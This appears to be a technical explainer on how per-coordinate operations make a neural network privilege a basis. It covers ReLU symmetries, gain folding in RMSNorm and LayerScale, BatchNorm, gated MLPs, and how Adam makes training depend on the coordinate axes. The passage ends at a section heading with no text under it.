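# Per-coordinate operations beyond activation functions that privilege a basis

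## What it means for a network to privilege a basis

Each layer of an artificial neural network produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, that the next layer takes in. Each number in the vector is a coordinate, which researchers often call a neuron or a unit. A vector of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The numbers give the point's position along a set of axes called the standard basis, which has one axis per coordinate. Other axes would describe the same point just as well. A privileged basis is a set of axes that a network's architecture or training makes special compared with a random rotation of them.

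Whether a network privileges a basis matters to anyone who wants to know what the network computes. Researchers can study the coordinates one at a time if the basis is privileged, but otherwise a single coordinate is no more worth studying than a random mixture of them all. Most of a network's arithmetic doesn't favor any set of axes, because multiplying by a matrix mixes the coordinates freely. Per-coordinate operations do, because they treat each coordinate separately. The best known are activation functions, but networks contain many others: learned gains that multiply each coordinate by its own number; gates that let more or less of a coordinate through; dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training; and penalties that push coordinates towards zero.

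### Features, directions and the residual stream

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the plural number of a noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Gender is a direction in this space, but it doesn't have to line up with one of the stored coordinates.

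A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the use of these extra directions to store more features than there are coordinates. It causes interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also appear slightly active. Interference is low if features are rarely active, since they are then rarely active together. In an example by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, it stored only the two most important. It began to store the others once they became rare.

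Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every block of the network reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They point out that blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. (They set aside the normalisation layers, which complicate this a little.)

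### Two hidden units, with and without a ReLU

A very small network shows the same freedom. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. The first matrix copies the inputs into the hidden units and the second, (1, 1), adds them up, so the output is x₁ + x₂. Now rotate the hidden vector by 45 degrees. The hidden units hold (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which are quite different quantities from before. Change the second matrix to (0, √2), however, and the output is x₁ + x₂ again. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the general form, where W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices and R is any rotation:

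W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

The rotation and its inverse cancel, so the network's output stays the same. But another rotation could change anything a researcher learns by looking at the first hidden unit of such a network.

This stops working when there is a ReLU between the two matrices. A ReLU replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network now computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). For the input (−1, 1), the output is 1. In the rotated version, the hidden vector for that input is (−√2, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Any second matrix maps this to 0, so changing its weights cannot restore the output of 1.

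Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. So does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, count an invertible matrix A as allowed if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z) for every vector z, so that the next layer can undo B. Without an activation function, every invertible A is allowed, so choosing A for a thousand units means setting a million numbers. With the ReLU, they prove that only reorderings, positive rescalings and combinations of the two are allowed, which leaves a thousand numbers and a choice of order. These matrices can relabel the axes but don't move them. Godfrey and colleagues also show the converse,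 that any linear map that sends the set of positive half-axes to itself is allowed.

The ReLU breaks the network's rotational symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, not because it is nonlinear. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) studies nonlinear functions that stretch or shrink the whole vector by an amount that depends only on its length. Rotating before such a function gives the same result as rotating after it, so no axis stands out. Other per-coordinate operations can also break this symmetry, even if they have nothing to do with activation functions.

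### Three senses of "privileged"

People use the word for at least three different things.

1. The architecture permits few changes of basis. This follows from the equations, and it is true of every network with that architecture, trained or not.
2. In the trained network, the data line up with the coordinates. Activations or features favour the stored axes over randomly rotated ones.
3. Single coordinates have a meaning that a person can read, and the meaning survives causal tests, in which a researcher changes the coordinate and watches what the network does.

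The usual definition blurs the architectural sense of a privileged basis with the alignment of features to that basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, "potentially encouraging features to align with the basis dimensions". Elhage and colleagues warn that this alignment often doesn't happen.

One of their toy networks has architectural privilege without alignment. It had a ReLU on its hidden layer and only had to reproduce its inputs. When it could also learn a bias (a constant added to each hidden unit), training made all the biases positive, which kept the units in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The architecture still privileges the basis, because rotating the hidden layer can change the ReLU's effect on some possible inputs. But the layer was linear on the inputs the network received,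 so the loss did not favor the stored axes.

Apart from normalisation, nothing in the transformer architecture singles out particular axes of the residual stream, yet trained transformers favour the coordinate axes in which it is stored.

Alignment without readable units also occurs in the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained hidden layers of five ReLU neurons on ten features. As the features became rarer, neurons went from carrying one feature each (monosemantic) to carrying several (polysemantic), so a single neuron would respond to unrelated things. But each feature still typically belonged to a definite set of neurons rather than being spread evenly over the layer, a pattern that a random rotation would destroy.

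### Testing what the architecture permits

We can test algebraically whether an operation privileges a basis in the architectural sense, by working out which changes of basis the neighbouring weights can undo. Experiments can also help, because later layers might learn to cope with a rotation that they can't undo exactly.

Godfrey and colleagues tried this on a five-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance of this size would have reduced accuracy as much as the rotation.

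Brown and colleagues went further a year later with a similar classifier, trained to 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained everything above, then did the same with the second layer, and so on up the network. Even with retraining, accuracy fell about as far as it did when they filled the same layers with random weights and never trained them. Rotating a single layer also lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger for deeper layers.

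So a trained network of this kind depends on its own axes, but the task doesn't necessarily determine which axes those are. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, matched their neurons as well as possible, and measured how closely the pairs agreed. The agreement hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower than between two untrained networks. The axes a network comes to depend on therefore differ from one training run to another.

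### Testing whether the data line up

Alignment is a property of the activations, so it has to be measured. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) proposed doing this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. They compute kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's activation vector, then average over many tokens.

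If no basis is privileged, the axes have no special meaning, so each feature should point in a random direction. Drawing every coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the resulting vector to length one gives a random direction, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from all sides. The coordinates of a random feature direction therefore behave like Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian.

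If instead a vector has 100 coordinates and its one active feature lies exactly on an axis, one entry is large, 99 are zero, and the kurtosis is about 98. A random rotation spreads the vector's length over all the coordinates, about a tenth of it on each, and lowers the kurtosis to roughly 3. Elhage and colleagues therefore include a control, in which they apply one fixed random rotation to all the activations and compute the kurtosis again. Rotation changes no distance or angle between vectors, so if the kurtosis is well above 3 for the original activations and 3 for the rotated copy, the heavy tails are specific to the axes in which the activations are stored.

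A privileged basis can still have a kurtosis of 3, as Elhage and colleagues note. If each of 100 features has its own coordinate and takes Gaussian values with the same spread, the coordinates align perfectly with the features, but the kurtosis is still 3. They consider this unlikely in practice because many features seem to be absent most of the time, which produces heavy tails. Conversely, a single outlying coordinate can raise the kurtosis even if the other 99 are arbitrary, because the fourth power gives extreme values enormous weight.

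Another approach is to compare networks. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran 627 sentences through 12 language models, including three sizes of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. They used some of the sentences to match each residual-stream coordinate in one model to the most similar coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the stored axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the stored axes, which is why the title includes the word "partially".

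This result conflicts less with the earlier finding about random starting points than it seems to. Brown and colleagues asked whether the neurons of two image classifiers correspond one to one, and found that they mostly don't. De Varda and colleagues tested a much weaker condition, whether stored axes agree better than rotated ones.

### Testing whether a coordinate can be read

The usual first step in interpreting a coordinate is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common, but this can mislead. In toy networks trained to compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with one primary feature, which had a large weight, and some secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the primary feature, so the neuron would seem to represent only that feature, even though its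 weaker activations would come from a mixture. Earlier work had described the same pattern in real language models.

A readable coordinate is also weak evidence of a privileged basis on its own, because random directions sometimes look readable too. Godfrey and colleagues therefore counted how many units in image networks matched a concept on a fixed list of visual concepts, then rotated the layer and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50 (a common image classifier), whose blocks end in a ReLU, the count fell as the rotation grew. In a version trained without that final ReLU, the count did not fall, though it was much lower before rotation. In a third network, which also lacks an activation function at that point, rotation increased the count. This is good evidence that architectural privilege can lead to readable units, though it covers only three networks and one list of concepts.

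De Varda and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on language models, using linguistic properties such as grammatical well-formedness and the emotional tone of words. In all five groups of properties, the single best coordinate beat the single best rotated direction on average, with a correlation higher by 0.018 to 0.054. They add that a coordinate can track a property more closely than a random direction and still respond to other things.

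Intervening on a coordinate gives the strongest evidence. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found a "dog" neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping the neuron, or holding it at a chosen value, made the chat version always talk about dogs when asked for its favourite animal. This shows that the neuron can change the output, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary text. The natural test for that is ablation, which replaces a coordinate's value with zero or its average to see what the network then does worse.

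Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this in the base version of the same model for subject-verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are". They looked for a set of neurons that passes two checks. The model should still choose the right verb when every neuron outside the set is held at its average, and it should lose that preference when the set itself is held at its average. About 200 neurons came close to passing both, counting a neuron separately at each word position. These neurons sit in the hidden layer of the model's MLPs, the parts of each block that apply an activation function to every coordinate. The next matrix mixes them into the MLP's output, and no per-coordinate function follows. When Arora and colleagues compared the hidden layer with the output using an older method of ranking coordinates, the sets they found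 in the output were about 100 times larger. They suspect that the activation function explains the gap.

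## Which per-coordinate operations can be absorbed into neighbouring weights

A learned gain can be written as a diagonal matrix, with one number for each coordinate (g₁, g₂ and so on) along the diagonal. It acts on each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does, but it often doesn't privilege the basis in the architectural sense, because a neighbouring weight matrix can absorb it.

### The folding test

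Suppose a network multiplies a vector h by a gain D and then by a weight matrix W. The order of grouping makes no difference to the product:

W(Dh) = (WD)h

The gain is foldable because we can multiply each column of W by the matching gain, set all the gains to 1, and get the same output for every input. Any invertible matrix A is then an allowed change of basis for h, because the next matrix can become WDA⁻¹, and (WDA⁻¹)(Ah) = WDh. A gain that comes straight after a weight matrix can be folded back into that matrix's rows, since D(Wx) = (DW)x. A fixed vector b added to h can also be folded, because W(h + b) = Wh + Wb, and the next layer's bias can absorb Wb.

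Folding fails if the gain depends on the input, because W is the same for every input and can't contain factors that change. It also fails if there is no neighbouring weight matrix to absorb the gain. An activation function between the gain and the matrix can also prevent folding, depending on the function. A positive scale passes through a ReLU but not through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. For example, doubling SiLU's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.73 to 1.76. *Astro* (2026), which presents a method for compressing language models, lists this as one barrier to absorbing a scale into earlier weights.

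An input-dependent factor is harmless if it is the same number s for all coordinates, because W(sh) = s(Wh) for any W.

### What remains if the gain stays separate

Take the gain D = diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Let R rotate the plane by 45 degrees. To have the same effect on a rotated vector, one must rotate it back, apply D and rotate it again. The combined matrix, written row by row, is

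RDR⁻¹ = [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]]

The entries of 0.75 mix the two coordinates, which no pair of gains can do.

The same thing happens with almost any gain and any rotation. A change of basis A leaves D as it is only if the two matrices commute, meaning AD = DA. The entry in row i and column j is aᵢⱼgⱼ on the left and gᵢaᵢⱼ on the right, so

(gᵢ − gⱼ)aᵢⱼ = 0

for every i and j. If all the gains are different, every entry of A off the diagonal must be zero, so A is itself diagonal. If two gains are equal, the entries of A that connect their coordinates can take any value. Coordinates with the same gain therefore form a block within which A can mix them freely. With the gains (2, 2, 1/2), for example, one can rotate the first two coordinates into each other but can't mix either with the third.

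If the gains can also change to a new set, D′, the condition becomes AD = D′A, or (g′ᵢ − gⱼ)aᵢⱼ = 0. If the old gains are all different, each new gain can equal at most one of them, so each row of A has exactly one non-zero entry. A then reorders and rescales the coordinates. If A must also preserve lengths, it can rescale them only by changing their signs, so it is a signed permutation.

Folding the gain into the next weight matrix removes the obstacle. Suppose that matrix is (1, 1), which adds the two coordinates. Folding in the gain makes it (2, 1/2), and the rotation then makes it (2, 1/2)R⁻¹, which is about (1.06, 1.77). For h = (1, 0), the original network outputs 2. The rotated vector is about (0.71, 0.71), so the rotated network outputs 1.06 × 0.71 + 1.77 × 0.71, which is also 2 up to rounding. The matrix that mixes the coordinates is now part of a weight matrix, which can mix them.

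### The gain in front of a transformer block

Language models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 apply RMSNorm before each block. RMSNorm divides the residual stream vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The result goes directly into the block's input matrices, so the gain can be folded into all of them. These are the query, key and value matrices in an attention block, or the first matrices in an MLP.

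The remaining operation, the division, commutes with rotations and reflections because they preserve a vector's length, but not with changes of basis that stretch some directions more than others. We can therefore rotate the residual stream freely, but we can't apply an arbitrary invertible matrix to it, as we could with a purely linear layer. With a thousand channels, choosing a rotation means setting 499,500 numbers, about half as many as for an invertible matrix. If the gains are kept separate from the neighbouring weights and are all different, no continuous choices remain.

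*Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) gives a short derivation for a whole block. The block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is whatever nonlinear operation lies between its two matrices. If a matrix Q rotates the stream, replacing W_in with W_inQ⁻¹ cancels the rotation before it reaches σ, so σ receives the same numbers as before. Replacing W_out with QW_out restores the rotation, so the block outputs QF(x). Adding this to the rotated stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old sum in the new basis. The same argument applies to the next block. The matrix that embeds the input tokens must also be rotated, and the final matrix must cancel the rotation.

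*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) introduced this property as "computational invariance" and extended it to LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. The subtraction singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all equal. But it is a fixed linear map, so it can be folded into the embedding and the output matrix of every earlier block, which leaves an RMSNorm.

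SliceGPT uses this rotational freedom to make models smaller. It rotates the stream so that most of the activations' variation lies in the leading coordinates, then deletes the others. With 25% of the coordinates deleted, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its performance on tasks given without examples, and 99% after some further training. Ashkboos and colleagues had first tried deleting the columns or rows with the smallest norms, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

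They had also planned to use one rotation throughout, but the activations at different blocks varied along different directions. Giving each block its own rotation required an extra matrix on the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a block unchanged, because that path has no weight matrix to absorb the difference between two rotations. Without the extra matrix, all layers must share one rotation of the stream.

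*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used the same freedom for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A few channels in a language model hold much larger values than the others, which makes the activations hard to store in 4 bits. QuaRot folds each RMSNorm gain into the matrices that follow, then rotates the stream with a random matrix that spreads every channel over all the others. Ashkboos and colleagues state that the rotation works only if no rescaling remains in the RMSNorm. With this method, quantising Llama-2 70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

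Weight tying, where a model uses a single matrix both to embed tokens and to score candidates for the next token, is an exception. The gain of the last RMSNorm folds into the scoring matrix but not into the embedding, so folding it requires two separate matrices. If the model has to keep a single matrix, a rotation R is possible only if RDR⁻¹ is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. When the gains are distinct, only signed permutations meet this condition.

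Sweeney (2026), in the preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are kept separate and are all distinct, the only remaining symmetries of an RMSNorm transformer's residual stream are signed permutations. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights restores all rotations. Channels with equal gains could in principle still be rotated among themselves, but their gains would have to match in every RMSNorm the stream passes through. In five public models, Sweeney found single layers with up to 345 channels involved in ties, but no pair of channels with equal gains in every RMSNorm.

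He also checked the result numerically. Random permitted relabelings changed the outputs of seven transformers by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of separate channels in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by 105.8. This happens because flipping only some signs changes the average that LayerNorm subtracts.

Whether to fold depends on the purpose. Folding is appropriate for finding out which changes of basis preserve the function, because the folded network has the same architecture with its gains set to 1. But copying a list of important channels from one model to another requires each channel to remain a single channel, and even then signs matter. Sweeney moved a small update trained to classify sentence sentiment into a relabeled copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy was 94.4% when he tracked the signs and 52.3% when he ignored them.

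### The gain between a block and the residual stream

Gains can also be applied at the end of a block. LayerScale, a technique from image transformers, multiplies each coordinate of a block's output by a learned gain before adding the output to the residual stream. The gain immediately follows the block's output matrix, so it can be folded into that matrix's rows. LayerScale therefore places no restriction of its own on the basis.

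A gain can't be absorbed into the output matrix when a normalisation step separates them. In Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, each block's output goes through a further RMSNorm before it joins the residual stream, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes. In a check that the blocks' contributions add up to the change in the stream, the median relative error was 0.94 when the contributions were measured before this RMSNorm and less than one part in ten million when they were measured after it.

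This gain can't be folded back into the output matrix, because that would change the length of the vector being normalised. Suppose the gain is diag(2, 1/2), the matrix outputs are (1, 0) and (3, 4), and, for simplicity, normalisation divides by length. Normalising and then applying the gain gives (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.4). Applying the gain first, as folding would, gives (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.32). The first result is too small by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.26, so no single constant can correct both.

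The gain can't be folded forwards into later layers either, because an addition follows it. Doing so would require rescaling the channels of the whole stream, and the other RMSNorms don't commute with that rescaling.

Some rotations of the stream can't be absorbed into the output matrix and the gain. In two dimensions, for example, the normalised outputs lie on a circle, and the gain diag(2, 1/2) stretches it into an ellipse four times as long as it is wide, with its long axis along the first coordinate. If the stream rotates by 45 degrees, the block's contributions have to lie on an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees. No gain can produce that ellipse, because gains only stretch the circle along the coordinate axes. Rotating the output matrix doesn't tilt the ellipse either, because it only moves points around the circle before the gain is applied.

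If the block's outputs can point in every direction, a rotation R is possible in any number of dimensions only if RD²R⁻¹ is diagonal. The commuting argument then applies to the squares of the gains. Only signed permutations are possible if the squares are all different, while every rotation is possible if they are all equal, because the gains then map a sphere to a sphere.

The older "post-norm" layout, which normalises the stream after each addition, has a similar problem because its gain acts on the vector that continues along the skip connection, where there is no matrix to absorb it.

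*Pangu Light* (2025) removes the extra normalisation after training from the Pangu language models, which also normalise their blocks' outputs. It replaces the normalisation with a fixed set of absorbed parameters. By the algebra above, this can be exact only if the root mean square of a block's output is the same for every input. But once the division is removed, the remaining scale is next to the output matrix, as in LayerScale, and can be folded into it.

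The Qwen3 models have another gain with no matrix after it. They normalise the queries and keys inside each attention head, apply a gain, and then apply a rotation that depends on the token's position. *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations for Extreme Low-Bit LLM Quantization* (2026) rotates the queries and keys before their normalisation, so it has to replace each vector of gains with a full matrix. That matrix must also return the query or key to its original basis, because the position-dependent rotation doesn't commute with an arbitrary rotation of the head.

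### BatchNorm at inference and in training

BatchNorm, which is common in image classifiers, shifts and rescales each channel separately. At inference it uses a mean μ and variance v that it has stored for each channel, along with a learned gain γ and shift β:

y = γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. None of these numbers depends on the input, so the operation is a fixed gain plus a fixed shift. It usually follows a convolution, which is linear, so it can be folded into that convolution. Any limit on the basis then comes from the next operation, usually a ReLU, which allows reorderings and positive rescalings of the channels.

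During training, BatchNorm computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so each channel's scale changes from batch to batch and no fixed matrix can absorb it. Suppose two channels have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1 in one batch and 1 and 4 in another. BatchNorm turns the input (2, 2) into (1, 2) in the first batch and (2, 1) in the second. If the channels are first rotated by 45 degrees, both have a variance of 2.5 in both batches, so the input produces the same output in each. No fixed matrix applied afterwards can recover the original outputs, because they differ between the batches.

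Rescaling a channel, by contrast, has no effect, because BatchNorm divides by the channel's own spread. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this as a symmetry of the incoming weights alone, since multiplying them by any positive factor changes nothing downstream. A negative factor flips the sign of the output, but the learned gain can flip it back. So BatchNorm in training allows reorderings and non-zero rescalings, but generally not rotations. A network can therefore lose an obstacle to rotation when it switches from training to inference, even though its weights stay the same.

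### Scaling that depends on the input

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, used in image classifiers, multiply each channel by a factor computed from the picture. The block averages each channel over the picture and passes the averages through a small network, which outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel. The block usually sits between a convolution and the addition to the skip connection. If one picture gives two channels the factors 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, a neighbouring matrix can't absorb both pairs because its weights are the same for every picture.

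The commuting argument also covers this case. Let the factors be S for one input and T for another, both diagonal matrices, and let S′ and T′ be the factors in the new basis. A change of basis A is allowed if one matrix B, which the next layer can undo, satisfies S′A = BS and T′A = BT. Eliminating B gives

A(T⁻¹S) = (T′⁻¹S′)A

This is the earlier condition, with the gains replaced by the ratios between the two inputs' factors. The ratios in the example, 9 and 1/9, differ, so only reorderings and rescalings are possible. If the ratios were equal across coordinates for every pair of inputs, the operation would be a fixed gain multiplied by a single input-dependent number, and the fixed gain could be absorbed into the neighbouring weights.

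Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, contain a similar operation called AdaLN, a LayerNorm whose gain and shift depend on the current step. *KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi et al., 2026) gives a condition for moving a transformation T through a normalisation layer into the weights before it: Norm(xT)T⁻¹ = Norm(x). It points out that AdaLN doesn't satisfy this condition, whereas compression methods for language models can absorb their transformations through RMSNorm. The condition is stricter than the folding test, because it doesn't let neighbouring weights absorb part of the layer. An ordinary LayerNorm fails the condition but becomes an RMSNorm after folding. AdaLN can't be folded this way because its gain changes from step to step. A compression method that transforms the activations therefore has to repeat the transformation at every linear layer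 and every step, which adds to the computation needed to generate an image.

Gated MLPs in language models apply input-dependent scaling when they multiply SiLU(W_gate x) and W_up x coordinate by coordinate. A third matrix, W_down, then acts on the product. Reordering the coordinates consistently in all three matrices leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying a row of W_up by any non-zero number and dividing the matching column of W_down by it. But a general rotation of the product can't be absorbed into W_gate and W_up. *PrismQuant* (2026), another quantisation method, therefore absorbs its rotation of the residual stream entirely into the weights but rotates the product while the model runs, as QuaRot does. In both methods, W_down then cancels the rotation of the product.

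### A hierarchy of allowed changes

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parts of a network by the changes of basis they permit. Activation functions such as GELU and tanh permit permutations, which reorder the coordinates. ReLU also permits semi-permutations, which can split a unit into several copies whose outputs add up to the original. RMSNorm without its gain permits orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections). Linear layers and the path through an attention head's value and output matrices permit any invertible matrix.

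The hierarchy is a useful ordering of how strongly an operation ties a network to its coordinates. As sets of matrices, its classes aren't quite nested, although Theus and colleagues present each as a strict subset of the next. A semi-permutation that splits a unit into two equal halves turns a vector of length 1 into (1/2, 1/2), which has length 0.71, so the semi-permutation isn't orthogonal. The hierarchy also has no separate class for the rescalings that ReLU, BatchNorm and gated layers allow.

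Averaging the weights of two separately trained transformers normally gives a poor network, even if both are good. Theus and colleagues first aligned the two networks by fitting a rotation for the residual stream, reordering the MLP units and matching the attention heads. For pairs of Vision Transformers and pairs of GPT-2 models, the loss then stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Reordering alone had often left a barrier of high loss.

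The table gives the result for each operation, assuming that the gains or scaling factors differ between channels. "Signed permutations" are reorderings combined with sign flips.

| Operation | Before it | After it | Foldable? | Changes of basis that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain between two linear maps | Weight matrix | Weight matrix | Yes | Any invertible matrix |
| Gain of a pre-block RMSNorm | Division by the root mean square | Block's input matrices | Yes, forwards | Rotations and reflections of the whole stream |
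| LayerScale | Block's output matrix | Addition to the stream | Yes, backwards | All that the rest of the network allows |
| Gain on a normalised block output (Gemma-2) | Division by the root mean square | Addition to the stream | No, unless all gains have the same size | Signed permutations |
| BatchNorm at inference | Convolution | Usually a ReLU | Yes, backwards | With a ReLU, reorderings and positive rescalings |
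| BatchNorm in training | Convolution | Usually a ReLU | No | Reorderings and non-zero rescalings |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | Usually a convolution | Addition to the skip connection | No | Reorderings and rescalings |
| AdaLN | Normalisation | Block's input matrices | No | Signed permutations |
| Product in a gated MLP | Two weight matrices, one with an activation function | Weight matrix | No | Reorderings, and rescalings through W_up |

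The folding test concerns only the function a network computes. A Llama model computes the same function at full precision before and after QuaRot's rotation, yet a few channels have extreme values in the original and none do in the rotated copy. The test can't show which version training will produce, because a gain that folds exactly can still affect how the weights change during training. It also can't show whether any channel has a human-readable meaning.

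## How training favours coordinates that the architecture leaves free

A transformer with folded gains computes the same function in every rotation of its residual stream, so its training loss is also the same in every rotation. Yet in trained transformers a few channels have far larger values than the rest, and these outliers lie on the stored axes. Some other part of training must therefore depend on the axes. The leading candidate is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

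### Adam scales each weight separately

The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight θᵢ. If dᵢ is the weight's entry in the current gradient, one update is

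mᵢ ← β₁mᵢ + (1 − β₁)dᵢ

vᵢ ← β₂vᵢ + (1 − β₂)dᵢ²

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ/(√vᵢ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The average mᵢ smooths the gradient, and √vᵢ measures how large this weight's gradients have recently been. Dividing by √vᵢ lets a weight with tiny gradients move as far as one with huge gradients. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, so mᵢ/√vᵢ is 1 or −1 on the first step. Adam is therefore a per-coordinate operation on the list of weights. A matrix that takes the residual stream as input has one column of weights per channel, so rotating the stream mixes weights that Adam scales separately.

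The loss ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) depends only on the distance from the origin, so no axis is special. At the weights (3, 1), its gradient is also (3, 1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights to (2.7, 0.9), which is on the same line through the origin. Adam's first step subtracts 0.1 from each weight and gives (2.9, 0.9), which points slightly more along the first axis.

Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the starting weights to (1.41, 2.83) but leaves the loss formula the same. Gradient descent moves the weights to (1.27, 2.55), and undoing the rotation gives (2.7, 0.9) again. Adam's step depends on the axes, so its result changes. It moves the weights to (1.31, 2.73), and undoing the rotation gives (2.86, 1.00), which points slightly less along the first axis than the starting weights did.

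*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces this to the squaring in vᵢ. Squaring each entry and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs causes no such problem, so Adam respects signed permutations, the same changes of basis that remain in an RMSNorm transformer with separate gains. Singh also proves that several other optimisers respect all such rotations. They include gradient descent with momentum, a version of Adam that divides the whole gradient by one shared scale, and Muon, which sets the non-zero singular values of each update matrix to 1.

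Singh tested this on attention heads. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both matrices together leaves the function unchanged. He trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. The two copies were indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56% in relative size.

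In the two-weight example, moving around a circle doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Adam's rescaling adds one. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in small image classifiers. In networks without activation functions, the part of Adam's update that left the function unchanged had 38% to 86% of the length of the whole update. The gradient doesn't counteract this movement, so it can build up over training. A transformer has fewer directions that leave the function unchanged, but they include any rotation of a residual stream that lacks a separate gain for each coordinate.

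### A foldable gain still alters the path of training

The gains themselves are another possible cause. Suppose channel j has a gain gⱼ, and the next matrix multiplies the channel by a column of weights wⱼ. The function depends only on the product uⱼ = gⱼwⱼ. Let qⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to this product. If the gain has been folded into the matrix, a step of gradient descent changes uⱼ by −ηqⱼ. If it is separate, the gradient for wⱼ is gⱼqⱼ and the gradient for gⱼ is the dot product wⱼ·qⱼ. For a small step, the product then changes by about

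−η[gⱼ²qⱼ + (wⱼ·qⱼ)wⱼ]

The first term makes channels with large gains learn faster. With gains of 2 and 1/2, that term is multiplied by 4 in one channel and 1/4 in the other, a ratio of 16. The second term depends on the channel's own column and is present even at the start of training, when every gain is 1. So if each channel has its own gain, even plain gradient descent follows a path that depends on the axes. Folding the gains after training preserves the learned function but doesn't undo their effect on the path training took.

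If all channels share a single gain, the rotational symmetry returns. The shared gain's gradient is the sum of wⱼ·qⱼ over all channels, and this sum is the same in every rotated basis.

### The rotation experiments of 2023

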